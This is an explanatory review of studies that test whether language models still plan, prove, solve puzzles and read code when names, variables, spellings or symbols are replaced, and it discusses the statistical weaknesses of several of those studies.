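A model could score well on the renamed problems by recognizing the originals, since Blocksworld and Sokoban are famous and it may have learned strategies for them in training. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, inferring Sokoban, for example, from rules about pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

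The table shows the scores of four models. Each cell gives the number of problems solved with ordinary names, followed by the number solved with random strings.

| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Domains it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a net seven problems in each group. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost more in the group it didn't recognise. Its 95% retention in that group is strong evidence that it can plan in an unfamiliar vocabulary without knowing what the problem is about. However, a model can draw on a resemblance to something in its training data without mentioning it in its working.

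Recognition may still have helped with the other four domains. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more of their scores there than elsewhere, and DeepSeek-R1 kept only 24%. Losing the names may therefore do the most damage in those domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have lost more than seven problems if it had not recognised them. These problems may instead have been harder to begin with, so that the weaker models were already closer to the limit of what they could solve. The totals also combine losses and gains, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven Floortile problems but gained four in Transport.

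A smaller model provides clearer evidence that recognizing a renamed problem can help. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave 300 four-block problems to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, under many sets of names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and 5% to 48%, depending on the words, when other English words replaced them. With random strings such as "tltezi", it solved 65%. In its working on the random-string problems, it identified the problem as Blocksworld and matched each string to the action it stood for. It used about 2,000 tokens of working on these problems, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 with the replacement English words.

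QwQ-32B solved only 29% of problems with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", so lack of meaning alone does not explain why the strings were easier. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld, which would explain why it recognised one set of substitute names and not the others. Even with the set it recognised, it solved about a third fewer problems than with the ordinary names.

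A model that recognizes a renamed problem can still fail by answering with the original names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a model fine-tuned on planning problems with ordinary names. On renamed Blocksworld problems, the model produced no valid plans and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the ones in the prompt. The paper offers an optimistic reading, that the model connected the disguised problem to the original. If so, it did the hard part, recognizing the problem, but failed to translate its answer back into the prompt's names.

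### More working for the same problem

Renaming can make a model use more tokens even when it still solves the problem. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Part of the increase could come from the new names themselves, since random strings take more tokens to write.

But spelling can't explain a similar increase in QwQ-32B. When Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the Blocksworld names with ordinary words such as "attack" and "feast", the average length of its working grew from 3,633 tokens to 16,186, and its score fell to 35%. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, went from 556 tokens to 3,837 and from 92% to 18%. The new names were about as short as the old ones, so the models must have been doing more work on each problem. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues,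 QwQ-32B mostly compares states and tries out actions in the first half of its answers, and then begins to assemble a plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview also took longer when the names were changed, averaging 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld problems, 83 with misleading names and 111 with random strings. A classical planner took 0.12 seconds in every case.

An output limit can therefore lower retention. This may have happened with QwQ-32B, whose limit of 24,576 tokens was not far above its average output length on the renamed problems.

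### Replacing the names a quarter at a time

A smaller study appears to contradict the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. They replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones, such as "act3" for "stack" and "pred7" for "on". The 40 problems stayed the same, and a program checked each plan by simulating it.

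| Names replaced | Valid plans | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 27 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 19 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 |
| All | 40.0% | 16 |

The model's extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions were not met. It never declined to answer. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaningful names, since nothing else about the problems changed.

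The design is good, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, running from 52% to 80% with all the original names and from 26% to 55% with none. The small rise at the end is a difference of only one test problem. The experiment is stronger evidence of an overall decline than of any particular pattern in between, such as a sudden drop at some point.

In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 renamed ones. The two sets contained different problems, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of renaming than the step-by-step experiment, which kept the problems fixed. Still, the model solved 67.5% of another set of ordinary problems, so its scores depend heavily on which 40 problems a tester uses.

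Both studies can be right because their models and test conditions were very different. Qwen2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and Debnath and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. On ordinary problems, QwQ-32B used more than that on average, and on renamed ones it used about eight times as much. Qwen2.5-72B therefore had little room to work out what "act3" does before using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write up to 65,536 tokens and was trained to use them.

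The difficulty of the problems cannot explain the difference, because the model with the higher retention had the harder problems. Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on small problems with solutions of at most 12 steps, and its retention was 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retention was 94% in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, where some problems needed hundreds of steps.

Corrêa and colleagues also found declines as large as Qwen2.5-72B's. DeepSeek-R1 had the same 59% retention, and GPT-4.1 had 0%. Debnath and colleagues could not afford to test the leading commercial models and make no claim about them. Their experiment is good evidence that meaningful names still help an older model with little room to reason, but we can infer little from it about the best models of 2026.

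### Writing a program instead of a plan

The names matter less when a model doesn't have to write the plan itself. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's smaller Gemini models to read the rules of a domain and write a Python program that could solve any problem in it. In one version of the test, they replaced every name with a label, so "at" became "p2" and "dog" became "o1".

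The tests covered two kinds of program. One kind estimates how far a state is from the goal, which guides an ordinary search. With meaningless labels, these programs solved at least three more problems than with the original names in three of the ten domains, and at least three fewer in two. The other kind chooses each action directly. With meaningless labels, these programs did better in one domain and worse in two, including Blocksworld. In three domains they solved all 90 test problems, even though the model that wrote them had seen only the labels.

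Chen and colleagues say they don't know why removing the names sometimes helped. They generated ten programs per model for each domain and kept the one that did best on small training problems, which would hide many individual failures. But it makes sense that renaming would have a smaller effect here. A model that writes out a plan has to keep track of meaningless names at every step, sometimes for hundreds of steps, whereas a model that writes a program only has to understand the rules well enough to express them once. The computer then keeps track of the state, which doesn't require knowing what the names mean.

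## Do mathematics, logic and language puzzles survive renaming?

A computer can check a proof as strictly as it checks a plan if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Lean reports an error if any step doesn't follow from definitions and earlier results. As with plans, renaming doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

### Proofs with scrambled names

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, used this property to test models on the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises in which people learn Lean by building arithmetic from scratch. The game starts with zero, a function S that gives the next number, and two rules for addition:

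a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

An early exercise is to prove that 0 + a = a. The first rule doesn't prove this, because it only covers adding zero on the right. The proof first shows that the statement is true for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 by the first rule. It then shows that if the statement is true for b, it is also true for the next number, S(b). The second rule gives 0 + S(b) = S(0 + b), which equals S(b) because 0 + b = b by assumption. The same steps would work if "+" became "kXe" and S became "q7". Li's prompts supplied all the definitions and earlier theorems and ruled out Lean's library and its powerful automatic commands, so each exercise was self-contained.

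Li scrambled the names in 68 theorems at six levels, with λ running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A program replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, which is about 2% at λ = 0.2, 28% at 0.6 and 100% at 1. It also inserted and deleted some characters. Most names were still readable at λ = 0.2. Five models tried to prove each theorem five times at each level, and Lean checked their proofs.

| Model | Li's classification | p-value for differences in accuracy |
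|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Reasoning, specialised in proofs | 0.308 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences between the levels at least this large if scrambling had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy and the other three did not. All five models took significantly longer to answer when the names were scrambled, as o1-preview did on renamed planning problems.

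Li found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in the reasoning models, but this does not establish Li's conclusion that their accuracy stayed the same. If a model has an 80% chance of proving each theorem, its average over five runs of 68 theorems has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about three. The test could therefore easily miss a real loss of four or five points. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is, if anything, weak evidence that scrambling did hurt it. The test also ignored the order of the levels, which makes a steady decline harder to detect.

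The evidence for separating GPT-4o from GPT-5 is also weak. Li tested five models, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise GPT-4o's p-value to 0.12. The results do show that scrambling hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that a collapse in the reasoning models' performance is very unlikely.

The models could have recognised ordinary arithmetic behind the new names, but Li found no answer in which a model translated the names back or mentioned the standard theory. Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones, perhaps because the remaining fragments distracted the models.

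Models that write Lean proofs are sensitive to other changes in how a theorem is written. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote 488 competition-style problems by, for example, reordering terms or applying simple algebra, and used Lean to verify that each new version was equivalent to the original. With eight attempts per problem, the share that the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on one half of the problems and from 61.7% to 59.7% on the other. Developers conventionally use the first half to choose between versions of a model, which may explain why rewriting lowered the score more on that half.

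These rewrites change more than names, since an equivalent statement can need a longer or shorter proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some original problems but solved a rewritten version on every attempt. Splitting 64 attempts among eight wordings, instead of using them all on the original, raised its score on the second half from 66.8% to 68.8%.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This is strong evidence against pure recitation, because no proof was previously known. It does not test renaming, because the problem kept its familiar names and the more than a century of literature attached to them.

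### Competition problems with new variables

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language and notation, where renaming usually changes less. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* covers all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates. It replaces the variables in each problem in four ways. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for example, V became the descriptive name "volume", the unrelated word "calendar", the misleading name "surfacearea" or the string "mnbvcxza". Eighteen models attempted each version once. The table shows five of the models.

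| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Random strings | Retention with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 93% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.2% | 92% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 72% |

Random strings lowered scores by about three points on average across the 18 models. These losses are much smaller than the early ones in Blocksworld, but the test is also much easier. Mathematicians choose letters for variables fairly freely, so V carries little information, and the renamed problems still contained words such as "cone", "prime" and "continuous". The Natural Number Game is the harder test because Li also scrambled the names of the mathematical concepts.

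Many of the individual failures had little to do with the new names. Of the problems they had originally solved, the models failed 36% when the variables were renamed to random strings and 30% when they were renamed to helpful descriptions. Descriptive names hardly changed the total scores, so new successes on other problems must have offset most of those failures, as happens when a model solves a hard problem on some attempts and not others. When four of the models retried renamed problems they had failed, with no help, they solved about a quarter of them.

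DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, did not do better. On 85 problems it answered in both versions, random strings lowered its score from 58.8% to 47.1%, so it retained 80% of its original score. The sample is small, so its true retention could be close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's or well below it.

The same researchers also wrote a new version of each problem that kept the plan of the proof but changed the setting and the answer, such as by giving the buoy one cone instead of two. Models scored about ten points lower on these versions on average, and the researchers conclude that models' main weakness is applying a plan in a new setting. But much of the drop probably occurred because the new versions were harder. A language model that compared the pairs without seeing any scores rated 487 of the new versions harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it rated equally hard, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points,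 from 21.5% to 18.1%, while no form of renaming lowered accuracy on the same problems by more than 2.0 points.

### GSM-Symbolic and its retests

The best-known test of this kind uses much easier problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. People often cite the study as if it made a single change, but it made several. Take the question "Sam picks 20 apricots and eats 5. How many are left?" The researchers could change:

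- the names, so that Priya picks 20 plums and eats 5
- the numbers, so that Sam picks 34 apricots and eats 17
- the information, by adding that four of the apricots are unusually small

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that renaming alone did the least harm. Models coped fairly well with new names but lost more accuracy with new numbers. When both changed, 21 of the 25 models scored lower on average than they had on the original questions. The researchers suggested contamination as one cause. They also hypothesised that models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

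GSM-Symbolic puts some weight on how much scores varied between its 50 sets of questions. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But each set had only 100 questions, so a model with an 80% chance of answering each one correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points from luck alone.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only four models. In five of the eight models, the change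 was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of a worked answer.

The caution about Li's results applies here too, because with only 100 original questions, the reanalysis could have missed a real loss of a few points in many of the 12 models that showed no significant change. It undermines the claim that nearly all models got worse, but it doesn't show that those 12 were unaffected.

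The added clauses lowered accuracy the most. In the 2024 study, a single irrelevant statement lowered it by up to 65%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 retest of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released these questions, so the retest used 945 new ones with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was almost the same as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked for clauses that a reasonable reader might think should affect the answer, and only the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant were kept. On those, the models lost between zero and two points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero.

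The ambiguity that many of the clauses introduced is a more likely explanation than newer models. Someone who mentions that four apricots are unusually small may well want them left out of the count. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the retest used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out.

The filter may have made the models look better than they are, though. For example, it removed a clause giving last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore. An AI auditor may find a clause ambiguous for the same reason that it confuses the models being tested, in which case the filter removes genuine mistakes. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which makes the result more convincing, but 117 questions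 are too few to rule out a loss of two or three points.

### Logic in roundabout wording

In logic problems, even the choice of meaningless names can affect how well a model does. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT applied logical rules to relations between people, such as friendship and trust. It did better when the relations had labels such as "r1" than when they had random strings of four to eight letters. The paper attributes the difference to the way models split random strings into tokens. A test that uses only random strings can therefore exaggerate how much a model needs meaningful names.

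A more recent benchmark, LogiQAte, keeps the names and rewrites the relations between them. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, wrote 1,108 questions of four kinds. They restated logical premises in convoluted ways, described relatives through other relatives, disguised the numbers in a series, and gave walking directions with added detours that cancel out. The table shows GPT-5's scores when the prompt included no solved examples. The scores for family questions are from the more roundabout of two rewrites.

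| Task | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Logical premises | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | 52% | 45% |
| Number series | 77% | 60% |
| Walking directions | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 98% to 56% is large, but it is weak evidence about the effect of renaming, because the rewritten questions require extra work even from a perfect solver, who has to untangle a double negative or follow more turns on a walk. In the hardest number series, a standard scrambling procedure turned each number into a 32-character code, so the task also depended on knowing or working out which number each code stood for. GPT-5 decoded one such series correctly, worked out that the missing number was 31, and then gave the next number in the series instead.

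Some of the rewrites also change the meaning. In one example, "A is the brother of B" is changed to say that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. A could then be B's brother, but he could also be married to the sister of B's wife. In another, "humans are mammals" becomes a denial that if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Denying "if P then Q" means asserting P and rejecting Q, so the new sentence also implies that at least one thing is not an animal.

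Borah and colleagues had two people check each rewritten question, and two student evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions. Most of the questions are therefore probably answerable as intended, and GPT-5's low scores reflect a real weakness in reading complicated statements. But a model that takes an ambiguous relation literally may lose marks even when its logic is sound.

### Languages with new spellings

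Language puzzles raise a different problem, because their words come from real languages that a model may know. The United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad sets puzzles for school students that give a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The student works out the grammar from these and translates new phrases. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but a solver who already speaks the language can skip the reasoning.

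In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage by respelling the languages in 82 puzzles. They swapped letters consistently throughout each puzzle and removed clues such as the language's name. The swaps could not be completely random, because separating letters that follow the same rule could make a puzzle much harder or even impossible. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair are pronounced with similar positions of the lips and tongue, which helps a solver find the rule. A respelling can exchange the pair e and i for the pair o and u, but it should keep each pair together. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle and generated up to six respellings of each. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked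 a sample and found that the same reasoning still solved every puzzle in it.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the respelled ones, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. They kept roughly 81% of their original score. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled puzzles, with 0.81 at the easiest level and less than 0.31 at the hardest. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.44 with it and 0.30 without.

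Scores fall at least partly because respelling keeps models from using what they already know about real languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o scored 0.08 in the original spelling and 0.02 in the new ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. Losses also tended to be largest for widely spoken languages, with drops of 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle and 57 on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the loss grew significantly with the number of speakers. Weak reasoning alone would not produce that pattern, because a respelled Japanese puzzle is as unfamiliar as a respelled puzzle in a language with few speakers.

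Memorised answers are a less likely cause, because the drop was about the same when the researchers tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before the organisers published them online.

Strange spelling may also make a puzzle harder in itself. In a trial on six of the easier puzzles, 172 people received either an original or a respelled version, and those with the respelled version scored 5.7 points lower. For models, unfamiliar spelling also changes the tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested the effect of this on Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model, by splitting the puzzles into single characters. Its score on the respelled puzzles fell from 0.050 to 0.035, so awkward tokens do not seem to explain its low score on them. Its score on the originals fell further, from 0.087 to 0.053, so splitting up familiar words lowered its score about as much as respelling them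 did. With scores this low, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of no longer recognising the language.

GPT-5's score falls to 0.29 when only its worst result across the different spellings of each question counts. Some of that fall would occur even if spelling made no difference, because the worst of several attempts is usually below average. The full drop therefore can't be taken as evidence of unreliable reasoning.

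The comparison with people suggests that weak reasoning explains little of the loss, at least on easier puzzles. On the six puzzles from the trial, the average model lost 8.6 points, but the reasoning models lost 5.8, almost exactly as much as the people did. Harder puzzles may be different. Nobody has tested people on respelled versions of those, and the models' losses on them depended most clearly on how widely spoken the language was.

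## How much do models rely on names when they read code?

With the respelled language puzzles, a lower score could mean that a model could no longer use its knowledge of Japanese or Finnish, rather than that it reasoned badly. Code allows a cleaner test because a computer only needs to tell variables apart and ignores what their names mean. A tester can rename every variable and function consistently, then run both versions to confirm that they behave the same. Human readers, however, use names as the quickest clue to what code is for.

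Here is a four-line Python function with its names intact:

```python
def amount_due(bill, voucher):
    if voucher > bill:
        return 0
    return bill - voucher
```

And here it is with the names replaced:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    if v2 > v1:
        return 0
    return v1 - v2
```

Given 50 and 20, both versions return 30, and anyone can work that out from either one by following the lines in order. But only the original names show that the function calculates what a customer owes after using a voucher. Without them, it could just as well calculate a game character's health after an injury or the stock left in a warehouse after an order. Renaming should therefore make descriptions of the function's purpose worse. If it also makes predictions of the output worse, missing information can't be the reason.

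### Describing code and predicting its output

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on both tasks. None of these is a reasoning model. They describe code as having two channels of meaning: the structure, which determines what a program does, and the names, which show people what its author intended.

The programs came from two collections. ClassEval contains Python classes (bundles of related functions) written for recognisable purposes, such as playing Minesweeper. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. The table shows the scores, out of 100, that GPT-4o gave the models' summaries.

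| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Competition code, original names | Competition code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper program as a game and explained how a player wins. After the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Renaming hurt performance much less on competition code because the names there carry little information to begin with. The median variable name is about two characters long, compared with about eight in the classes. Many of these programs also follow well-known procedures that models can recognise from the code's structure. For example, the models still identified that one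 renamed function turned a string into a palindrome.

For output prediction, Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs (37 classes and 96 competition solutions) and ran each model five times. The models had to work through the code step by step. The table shows the four models' average score under each of the four renaming schemes.

| Names | Example | Classes | Competition code |
|---|---|---|---|
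| Original | | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders | `var1`, `method1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | long runs of nearly identical characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | `glucagon_d6` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Look-alike strings lowered scores the most, but they are a poor test of whether models rely on what names mean. They also make the variables hard to tell apart, which would make the code harder for a human to read too. Numbered placeholders are a fairer test, and they lowered scores by about four points on the classes and seven on the competition code.

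The averages hide large differences between models. With placeholders, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% to 65.3% on the competition code, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%. *When Names Disappear* reports double-digit drops for nearly all the models on this code, but only six of the 16 comparisons show a drop that large. The results for classes are imprecise because each of the 37 programs accounts for 2.7 percentage points of the score.

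### Names as cues to remembered answers

A program's instructions don't depend on the names in it, so a model that needs those names may not be following the instructions. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to predict the output of a Java program containing a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of tracing the program's loops. This gives the right answer if the method correctly computes the binomial coefficient, but if the code had a bug, the formula would give the output the programmer intended rather than the program's actual output.

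A model may also remember a particular program's output. Le and colleagues checked for this by giving the programs new inputs that led to different outputs, then counting how often a model still gave the old output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, where a match could easily be luck. On the competition code, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 samples with the original names, five with look-alike strings and two with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were nine, five and three. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on the competition code, where renaming also hurt it least.

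Part of the drop in output prediction therefore probably comes from an inflated original score. The test can't measure how much, because a model that has memorized an output may also be able to calculate it.

### Replacing the symbols of the language itself

The renamed Python function still contains `if`, `return` and a minus sign, which any model has seen millions of times. Thimmaiah and colleagues changed symbols like these in a small language based on C, gave models the new rules in the prompt, and asked for the final value of every variable. The variables in the human-written programs already had random names, so the names gave no clues about purpose even in the ordinary version.

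The table shows results for seven of the 11 models on three versions of 162 human-written programs: one with ordinary symbols, one with Caucasian Albanian letters in place of every operator and keyword, and one with exchanged meanings, so that + subtracts. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini are not reasoning models, but they wrote out their working in these tests.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | New symbols | Retention with new symbols | Exchanged meanings |
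|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 101% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 77% | 81% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 48% | 62% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 27% | 42% | 3% |

The strongest models did almost as well without the familiar symbols on these short programs (median length 19 lines). The title *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* fairly describes most of the models tested, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also coped when the symbols exchanged meanings.

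The weaker models failed even though they could read the rules. Most models scored close to 100% on a multiple-choice test that asked them to match rules with English descriptions, even when the rules were altered. But the notation did affect scores. The scores in the table come from rules that break each calculation into very small steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a coarser notation, QwQ-32B's score with exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single score would therefore be a poor guide to how well either model can follow an unfamiliar rule.

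Long programs were much harder. On automatically generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with ordinary symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with exchanged meanings. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17%. A small risk of misreading a symbol matters more when a program uses it hundreds of times. The new symbols also raised the median length from about 9,200 tokens to 19,000, which could explain some of the loss. The programs with exchanged meanings had exactly as many tokens as the originals, so length can't explain their lower scores.

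Thimmaiah and colleagues used the short programs to test the effect of tokens directly. They compared the Caucasian Albanian letters with a new set of symbols, each of which is a single token in GPT-4o-mini's vocabulary.

| GPT-4o-mini | Caucasian Albanian letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step rules, answer only | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step rules, written working | 21.8% | 19.3% |
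| Coarser rules, answer only | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Coarser rules, written working | 18.1% | 16.9% |

Scores were slightly lower with the single-token symbols in all four comparisons. If awkward tokens had caused the failures, these symbols should have restored much of the lost accuracy. With ordinary symbols, the same model had scored between 24% and 78%, depending on the rules and whether it wrote out its working. The result is good evidence against tokenisation as the main cause, but only for one small model from 2024. The repeat measurements were also rather unstable. With the coarser rules and written working, GPT-4o-mini had scored 38% on the Caucasian Albanian letters in the main experiment, twice its score in this one.

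### Comparing models with programmers

People rely on names too, so judging the models fairly requires a human comparison. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions with only pencil and paper. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gave the same 20 functions to seven small open models with at most eight billion parameters. The table shows the students and the three best-scoring models.

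| Solver | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

Renaming barely changed the students' accuracy. With only about 120 answers per version, a difference of two points could easily be chance. But renaming did slow the students down, as they averaged 140 seconds on the original functions and about a minute longer on the altered ones. Reasoning models similarly wrote more when planning problems had strange names. Rearranging the order in which the code ran lowered the students' accuracy more than renaming did, to about 34%.

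Meaningless names made almost no difference to the two best models, but misleading names lowered their scores by 11 or 12 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the misleading version also gave a false clue about what the whole function did, while the original and meaningless versions named every function `myFunct`. That neutral name may also explain why meaningless names did so little harm, since even the original version lacked a descriptive function name, which is usually the most informative name.

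The absolute scores can't show whether the models are better than students, because each model's score is an average over many prompt styles, some of which told it not to think or limited it to 50 tokens.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also compared which problems people and models found hard. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and a model find the problems difficult in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. This is a modest resemblance, but the measurement may understate it because each problem's difficulty for people was estimated from about six answers (600 answers across 100 combinations of function and version).

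The resemblance doesn't show that people and reasoning models think alike, because both would struggle with a function that requires many steps, however they went about it. The most experienced students also scored 40% on the original functions and 56% on those with misleading names, and no model showed such a rise. But that increase is based on only about 30 answers per version, so it could easily be chance.

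A model can also understand what code does and still repeat a wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a JavaScript simulation in which the force that pushes objects apart was named "attraction". Claude corrected names like this in readable code, but when Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the code heavily and asked Claude to restore it, Claude kept the wrong names in every run. In 15 of 17 runs, Claude's comments described the calculation correctly beside a wrong name. Warning Claude to check the names made no difference, but asking for a fresh implementation removed most of the errors.

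Keeping the names is defensible when restoring a program, because the original had them. The study also covers only two programs, and its author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. Still, the study is a useful warning that a wrong name in a model's answer does not prove the model misunderstood the code.

### Coding agents on real software

Most of these tests used small programs and models that were already old by late 2026. Newer models often work as agents, which can search a project's files, edit them and run tests over many steps. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. They renamed each project's own files, functions and variables using ordinary English words, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, but kept the names from Python and outside libraries.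 The agents saw only the new names, while a program translated their commands and passed them to the original project.

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, new names | Retention | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% | 46 → 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 86% | 11 → 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 83% | 20 → 33 |

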